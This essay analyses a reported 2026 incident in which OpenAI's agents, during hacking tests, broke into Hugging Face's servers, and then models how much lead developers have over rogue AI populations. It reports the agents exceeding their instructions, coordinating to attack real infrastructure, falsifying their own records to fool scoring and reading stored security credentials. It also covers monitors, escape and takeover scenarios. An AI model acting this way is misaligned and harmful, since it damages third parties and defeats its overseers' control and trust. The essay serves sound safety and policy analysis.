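The models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took over a program that a customer was running at the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account with another company. They used this access to reach other systems and store files, not to run more copies of themselves.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents pooled computing power across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They didn't have to earn money or find someone to rent them chips, as a rogue population might. If each copy of the model needs 32 H100s, as in the earlier example of a very large model, and can run 50 agents at once, 1,200 agents would need 24 copies, or 768 chips. Renting those chips would cost $46,000 to $74,000 a day. The population of 10,000 H100-equivalents debated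 at METR could run 13 groups of that size. Based on these guesses, an attack of this size doesn't seem to require a frontier developer's budget.

Getting the model would be harder, since OpenAI never released it. In this case the capability lag, L, was zero, because the attackers were the developer's own newest models. Hugging Face had no access to the main one. The optimists assume that rogue systems are some months behind, but that won't be true of systems that start inside a leading laboratory.

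### Who noticed

Hugging Face discovered the break-in through a language model that separates real signals from noise in its security alerts. The agents got in early on Saturday, and the company cut them off on Monday. In its post that Thursday, 16 July, it said only that it had detected the break-in "earlier this week". It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

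The agents went from running their first command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They were still copying source code more than 32 hours after that first command. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later report, reports a total of 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

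Hugging Face also had some luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

An ordinary security tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour on its own network eight days after the break-in. Two days before the alert, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already dealt with credentials taken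 in the attack.

OpenAI had a better tool, a set of AI monitors that read what agents write while they reason, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the claim may overstate how well they work. At least 7% of the agents METR studied also falsified small parts of their own records to fool the scoring system. A group that wanted to fool human investigators might have been more thorough.

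An earlier alert might not have been enough to stop the agents. OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June, correctly traced it to agents using a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the test. Under OpenAI's new rules, the monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes, and staff must then pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30. These rules would have stopped the agents by 13:03 if they had applied to the alert of 12:03 on 19 July. The first tests stopped at 17:37, and in between the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

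### Safeguards on the responders' side

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked them. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. So the staff turned to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that later managed the worm in Anthropic's replication tests. It helped them go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. They ran it on their own machines, so no stolen credentials left the company during the analysis.

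Hugging Face has not published how much time it lost before switching models, or whether the agents were still inside by then. It may have lost little time, since it hosts AI models and has its own chips. A hospital in the same position might have had no model to switch to. METR's investigators ran into the same blocks a few weeks later, and got past them because OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards. Few defenders could ask for that in an emergency.

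Safeguards slowed only the people responding to the attack, because OpenAI had turned off the attacking agents' safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. METR thinks those safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI also found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software of its normal products can make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. Safeguards on commercial models may therefore stop many attacks that begin with a paying customer.

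Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards, and advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that the US government had made limits on hacking ability a condition of releasing the commercial models. It also reports that Nvidia responded to the incident by launching an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools, though it regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. The case shows that defenders also benefit when open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would have had to negotiate with a commercial provider or read the records by hand.

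### Where the time went

The blocked analysis is the only delay to the defence that clearly came from a safety measure. Most of the other delays came from poor monitoring and from staff not passing on or acting on what they saw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both present these failures as the main news in OpenAI's report.

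A stricter safety requirement might have prevented the attack. After the outage, OpenAI paused its hacking tests, repaired the damaged service and resumed the tests on 7 July, before the people in charge understood that the agents had been communicating. A rule against restarting until somebody had explained the agents' behaviour would have delayed OpenAI's research, perhaps by weeks, without delaying anyone's defences. But the tests that exposed Hugging Face were themselves partly safety work, because a responsible developer has to know how dangerous a model is before releasing it.

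Late disclosure played a smaller part. Hugging Face went public three days after cutting the agents off, and OpenAI two days after its own alert, but the details took much longer to come out. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions about it. OpenAI presented an outline at a security conference on 5 August and published the full report three weeks later, so until then other developers running similar tests had little to learn from.

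An earlier private warning could have been more useful. By 26 May, agents had used credentials that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed. If OpenAI had noticed and told Hugging Face, the company would have had six weeks to look for other exposed credentials. It is impossible to say whether it would have found the ones the agents used in July.

So the case offers little support for the view that safety requirements are what slows the defence. It also offers little support for the view that developers would adapt faster than rogue AIs, because OpenAI had the chips, the models and a suitable monitor but was not using them to watch these agents.

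### Was this a rogue AI?

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) uses the word "rogue" in its headline. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, objects that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI". He wants to separate what the models did from what the system around them permitted. His objection has considerable merit, because the agents were trying to pass a test, OpenAI had given many of them tasks that may have been impossible, and its training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

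The agents went beyond their instructions, which told them to use only one particular flaw. Many attacked Hugging Face after writing that doing so was outside their task. One hesitated over causing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, one of OpenAI's researchers seemed spooked.

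The agents did not form a rogue population, because OpenAI could turn them off. They recruited agents that OpenAI had already launched, but did not set up new copies on machines of their own. The sudden stop on 12 July, which removed the attack's leaders, shows how much they depended on the company. The case therefore gives no evidence about whether such agents could earn enough to cover their costs or survive a determined search.

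OpenAI took ten days after the alert to shut everything down, even on its own machines. Its staff had reported by 23 July that all work involving this family of models had stopped, but they then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

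## Weighing the developers' lead against the delay

OpenAI's newest models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so the defenders had no lead at all. In most other cases they will have some lead, and splitting the deployment delay into parts shows what uses it up:

D = release time + access time + installation time

Release time ends when the developer first lets anyone outside use the capability. Access time ends when the people who maintain the software at risk have used the capability to write a fix. Installation time ends when the fix is running on the target computer. The defence is ahead wherever D is shorter than L, the capability lag.

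The delay D has usually been short enough against ordinary criminals. Sourbut writes that cyber attacks cost trillions of dollars a year but are largely manageable, and that much of the defence consists of finding flaws at least as soon as attackers do and patching them. A developer's extra chips would help with only part of this work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that a technology has its effects only once people build it into products and adopt them, and that there is a limit to how fast each stage can happen.

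### Mythos Preview as a trial run

The history of Anthropic's Mythos Preview gives rough values for both the delay, D, and the developers' lead, L. Anthropic's staff had the model on 24 February 2026. The first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, at attacking simulated networks came out on 4 November. L was therefore at most 253 days, or a little over eight months.

Partners got the model after 42 days. With two weeks to write a fix and the 87 days a typical organisation takes to install one, D is 143 days for a flaw that a partner found on the first day of access, which leaves 110 days to spare. But partners kept finding flaws through the summer, and fixes for any found after 26 July would have reached half the computers too late.

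The two-week figure also leaves out unfixed flaws, which on 2 November made up 88% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. For most of these, the delay D was already certain to exceed the lead L, however quickly computer owners installed updates.

An attacker with a capable model still has to find a flaw before exploiting it, so defenders have a little more time than these figures suggest, at least until a published fix shows attackers where to look.

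### Three new training methods

The next training method could be expensive, cheap or stolen. Suppose that in each case the developer tests the resulting system for three months, because the old tests don't suit it. Defenders then need another month to get access and prepare fixes. A cloud company installs the fixes at once, an ordinary organisation takes three months, and a factory that shuts down once a year takes up to 12. The total delay, D, is four months for the cloud company, seven for the ordinary organisation and up to 16 for the factory.

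| New method | L | Cloud company | Ordinary organisation | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a huge cluster | 10 months | 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead | Exposed for 6 months |
| Cheap and soon published | 2 months | Exposed for 2 months | Exposed for 5 months | Exposed for 14 months |
| Weights stolen at once | 0 | Exposed for 4 months | Exposed for 7 months | Exposed for 16 months |

If the method needs a huge cluster, the rogue population must wait until someone publishes an open-weight model that uses it. The ten-month figure is the three months of testing plus seven months, the upper end of the measured lag in hacking.

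Testing may not set the defence back if open-weight developers learn partly by copying the released system. They can't start copying until the release, so another month of tests adds a month to both the frontier developers' lead (L) and the delay (D). The ordinary organisation therefore stays three months ahead however long the tests take. This no longer holds if the open-weight developers work out the method themselves.

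With the cheap method, the rogue population doesn't have to wait for anyone's release, so each month of testing leaves defenders exposed for another month. But skipping the tests completely would protect only the cloud company, whose D would fall to one month. The ordinary organisation's D would fall to four months, which is still two months too long.

No developer can make D shorter than zero, so after an immediate theft the defence can only limit the damage. The stolen model's size helps the defence, because at 32 H100s per copy, a population with a few hundred chips can run only about ten copies of a frontier model. A low-compute method that works on small models has no such limit, so five months of exposure to it could do more harm than seven months of exposure to a stolen model.

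### Slow installers

Even if the average delay is shorter than the lead, many computers can still be exposed when the attackers catch up. With the Mythos figures, if half of the remaining computers get the fix every 87 days, the average wait is 126 days and the average delay D is 182 days, well below the lead L of 253 days. But 21% of the computers still don't have the fix when the attackers catch up, 197 days after it became available.

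The same assumption makes it possible to compare the value of faster releases with the value of faster installation. Here are the shares of computers still exposed on the day the attackers catch up:

| L | As above | No release time at all | Installation twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 253 days | 21% | 15% | 4% |
| 4 months | 59% | 42% | 35% |
| 2 months | 96% | 69% | 92% |

If the developers have an eight-month lead, eliminating the six weeks before release would protect another 6 computers in every 100, while doubling the speed of installation would protect another 17. With a two-month lead, release time matters far more than installation speed. The complaint that safety work holds up the defence is therefore mostly wrong when the lead is long, but has a good deal of truth when the lead is short.

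Real installation times are probably worse than this, because some devices never get an update. If a tenth of devices never do, that tenth stays exposed however long the developers' lead is. Attackers can also look for the slow machines. If an organisation has ten computers, each with an independent 21% chance of being exposed, the chance that all ten are patched is only about 10%. The true odds are better because IT departments patch many machines together, but an attacker may need only one forgotten server to get in.

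The quick installers protect the slow ones a little, much as vaccinated people protect the unvaccinated. A rogue population that attacks machines at random will succeed about a fifth as often when only a fifth of them are vulnerable. The loss rate needed to stop its growth falls by the same factor, from 2.4% a day to 0.5% in the earlier example of one success in a thousand attempts. This protection mostly disappears if the population can identify the vulnerable machines before it spends any effort on them.

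### How much testing is worth the delay

A developer that releases early risks a failure, and one that releases late leaves people unprotected in the meantime. A simple model shows how to balance the two. Suppose that each month of delay costs c and a failed release costs F, in whatever unit of harm one likes. Without tests the release fails with probability p. Testing for t months lowers this to p·e^(−t/T), where T is the time in which testing removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The expected total cost is

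c·t + F·p·e^(−t/T)

Delay adds c per month, while testing saves (pF/T)·e^(−t/T) per month, which is a lot at first and then less and less. The developer should stop when the two are equal:

t = T·ln(pF/(cT))

Suppose the chance of failure is 20%, a failure does 100 units of harm, and T is one month. If each month of delay does 2 units of harm, the best testing time is ln 10, or about 2.3 months. If each month does 10 units, the best testing time is ln 2, or about 0.7 months. If each month does 20 units or more, the developer should release immediately.

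In the 2.3-month case, testing cuts the expected loss from 20 to 6.6 and leaves a 2% chance of failure. In the 0.7-month case, it cuts the loss only to 16.9 and leaves a 10% chance of failure. The remaining chance of failure at the best stopping point is always cT/F, which doesn't depend on p. A model that looks twice as dangerous at the start should therefore be tested longer (by 0.7 months here) but should end up just as safe.

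Faster tests would reduce both the delay and the remaining risk. If better tools halved T to two weeks, with c at 2, the best testing time would fall to 1.5 months, the remaining risk would halve to 1%, and the expected loss would drop to 4. Here a developer can use its chips to help the defence, as long as it also has people to read the results.

The harm from delay also changes over time. Another week of testing hurts only the slowest installers while D is well below L, but it hurts nearly everyone once the lead has run out. Suppose c is 2 for the first month, when the lead runs out, and 10 afterwards. At the end of that month, testing saves 7.4 per month, more than 2 but less than 10, so the developer should test until the lead runs out and release that day.

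### What the formula leaves out

Nobody has measured p, F or T for a frontier model, so the formula is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for setting a date. Its worst fault is that it treats the harm from a failed release as fixed and independent of the attackers, when a failed release could itself add to the rogue population.

In the earlier growth example with a 30% loss rate, a population needs 449 members to keep growing on average. If a faulty release lets 100 systems escape into a population of 100, the total of 200 will tend to shrink. If the population is already 400, the same mistake raises it to 500, which is enough to keep growing on average. F might be 100 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, which would raise the best testing time from 2.3 to 4.6 months. The escaped systems would also be the developer's newest, so L for that capability would drop to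 zero.

But delay is also more harmful when a population is close to its threshold, since a defensive system might stop it from growing. If c and F both rise tenfold, the best test length returns to 2.3 months, because it depends only on their ratio. Greater danger therefore does not by itself justify longer or shorter tests.

Some faults don't show up in tests. If half of the 20% risk comes from such faults, further testing removes less risk, and the best testing time falls from 2.3 months to 1.6. The developer would do better to put the extra effort into monitoring the system after release and being able to switch it off.

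Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that every incident reported by then had happened during tests of hacking ability. In several of them, Irregular, the outside company running the tests, had given the models internet access by mistake, so nothing had broken out. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and quotes Willison's view that such tests are "a spectacularly risky business". If each month of tests carries a 1% chance of an accident that causes a loss of 100, that adds 1 to c, and the best testing time falls from 2.3 months to 1.9. Isolating the tests better would be much more sensible than running fewer of them.

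The developer doesn't bear all the harm that its release decision causes. A company that expected to bear only a fifth of the harm from a failed release would set F at 20 and stop testing after 0.7 months, although 2.3 months would be best for everyone. A competitor's launch could push it to stop even sooner. But the developer also doesn't bear most of the harm that people suffer while they wait for protection, so a company that fears lawsuits might test for too long.

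### Easing the trade-off

Giving vetted defenders early access has the best record of any measure so far. A release to 50 organisations under contract leaves much less room for misuse than a release to everyone. If that lowers F from 100 to 25, the formula gives 0.9 months of tests before partners get the system and 2.3 months before the public does. Anthropic's actual times were longer, at 1.4 and 3.4 months, but in both cases the public's wait is about two and a half times the partners'. Partners mostly fix their own software, so some must be chosen because their fixes reach the neglected machines. Early access also gives thieves more targets.

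Staged rollout works well for faults that show up quickly. If the developer can stop at the first group of machines and undo the change, the loss from a failure might be 10 instead of 100. If c is 2, the formula then gives no separate testing period, and the first group of machines serves as the test. That is a reasonable way to release new detection rules, but it would be reckless with an AI system that might copy itself elsewhere, because the company can't withdraw copies that have already left. Rollback also does little against a system that behaves well until it is on every machine.

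For a cheap new method, D has to fall from seven months to less than two, and no single change is enough. Cutting installation to a week still leaves 4.25 months, and cutting testing to two weeks leaves 4.5. Developers and defenders would have to do both and already have signed access agreements, which would bring D down to about three weeks. Nobody can negotiate all that during an outbreak, so they would need to decide beforehand which tests the developer may shorten, who can order it, and which machines may receive a fix without the usual approvals.

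The legal side of this needs as much preparation as the technical side. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, suggest that organisations may start to write and install their own patches without waiting for the vendor. They expect this to improve security but warn that it raises questions about whether the patches are correct and compatible, and who is liable for them. A hospital that settled those questions with its scanner's manufacturer in advance could save weeks in an emergency.

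A developer can also use a system internally before releasing it. Its own network provides a realistic test, its staff can watch closely, and the weights can stay where they are. But an AI company's network is about the worst place for a system to misbehave, because it holds the weights, the training code and the chips. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers have reliable tools to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs, and that they quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research. Internal use without such tools is hardly a safe first stage, since OpenAI's agents were running on internal machines when they attacked Hugging Face.

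All of these measures affect D. Checks on cloud companies' customers instead raise the rogue population's loss rate and make large training runs harder to hide. In the earlier growth example, raising the loss rate from 20% to 30% increased the critical size from 31 to 449.

Such checks work much better against a large population. A rogue population running on 10,000 H100s needs 1,250 eight-chip servers. Suppose honest customers rent another 200,000 servers, and a check catches 80% of the rogue rentals but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It flags 1,000 rogue servers and 2,000 honest ones, so a third of the flagged servers are rogue. If the population has only ten servers, the check flags eight of them along with the same 2,000 honest ones, and investigators would have to examine about 250 servers to find each rogue one. The checks would also miss stolen computing power.

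Very thorough checks on who rents chips would also slow the defenders, who rent from the same cloud companies. The companies could avoid this delay by approving hospitals, security firms and universities in advance.

### Would a slowdown help the rogue side?

If the delay is too long and the tests are too short, one remedy is to pause work on making models more capable. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that calls for a pause grew after the summer's incidents. But a pause might stop only law-abiding developers, a concern AI safety researchers had debated two years earlier on the online forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

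The argument began with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024). Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who worked at a French AI safety centre, wanted a non-proliferation treaty. He thought that AI systems able to replicate, hide and adapt would be impossible to remove, and saw a 60% chance that they would lead to a gradual loss of human control. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, disagreed and gave the optimists' answer, that such systems would fall behind. *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies* preserves much of the exchange.

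Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, mostly accepted this, but he worried that people might want to slow AI development down and that the rogue systems might then overtake the companies. Segerie made a similar point in his reply.

Ngo gave both the same answer. He wrote that a world that could pause AI development "can also easily throttle" the rogue systems. He compared rogue AI to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the US and China were racing to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea would be a smaller problem throughout, and if the two powers had the will to end their race, they could also put pressure on North Korea.

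Greenblatt thought Ngo was probably right, "maybe 60% likely", but did not find that reassuring. He expected that cutting off rogue systems completely would be considerably harder than slowing the companies down. He estimated that having fairly powerful AI systems at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. If he meant a relative drop, a 50% chance of success would fall to 40%. Another participant added that a company's forbidden project would be easier to find because companies, unlike rogue populations, need human employees.

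Hjalmar Wijk of METR took a middle position. He agreed that the world could limit the scale of a rogue population and shut it out of most of the chip supply. But he thought eliminating it might be very hard even with a concerted effort, because dozens or hundreds of separate cells could survive, as insurgent groups and hacker networks have. Ngo thought it would be relatively easy to stop such a population from paying for chips. Greenblatt doubted this, and another reader said they had just rented three eight-chip servers without any identity check.

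Distinguishing between throttling a rogue population and eliminating it resolves much of this disagreement. Ngo's argument requires only throttling. A population held to a few hundred chips would not overtake anyone during a pause of a year or two, even if nobody could find its last members. But his comparison with North Korea is less reassuring than he intended, because North Korea did build nuclear weapons despite years of pressure from both the US and China, and it needed equipment far more visible than a rented server.

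Donald Hobson raised a different objection, that a population good at hacking might steal more computing power than the companies own, perhaps over 90% of the internet. Most of the internet's devices would be nearly useless to it. By the earlier estimate, a million television boxes running a small model match about 26 H100s. A population that could take over data centres would be a more serious threat, and limiting how much computing power it could rent would not stop it.

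The two sides also disagreed about how rogue systems would improve during a pause. Segerie's post cited the idea that natural selection favours AI systems over humans, which Ngo called a fairly weak argument. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* describes a model in which cooperative and uncooperative AI systems compete. Its central estimate gives neither an advantage, with wide uncertainty in both directions. Segerie replied to Ngo that he had never expected evolution to produce most of the improvement. He expected it to come from open-source developers finding ways to make models smaller and run them across many machines.

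That reply matters more than the argument about evolution, because it shows which kind of pause would be dangerous. If every company stopped, including those that publish open-weight models, the rogue population would lose its main source of better models and would have to train its own with perhaps 400 times fewer chips than a developer. If only the leading American companies stopped, open-weight developers could keep publishing. They currently trail by four to seven months in hacking, so they could catch up in about that time, and a rogue population could then download models as good as the defenders' own.

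Holden Karnofsky's essay *We're Not Ready* made a similar distinction without discussing rogue AI. He was hopeful about a moratorium that sent a strong signal to other countries, but thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next government might overturn, was enforced unevenly, and didn't affect hardware or algorithms. He described both views as guesses. A weakly enforced pause looks even worse if there are rogue AIs, because a government that can't check on its own companies is unlikely to find a rogue population running on a few hundred rented servers. The checks on cloud customers would have to be working before the pause began.

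A pause would give the defence time to catch up on installing fixes, since work on fixing software could continue. But it would need to be long. On 2 November, maintainers still had about 4,460 unfixed reports from Anthropic and were fixing about three a day. At that pace, they would clear about a quarter of them in a year, even if no new reports arrived.
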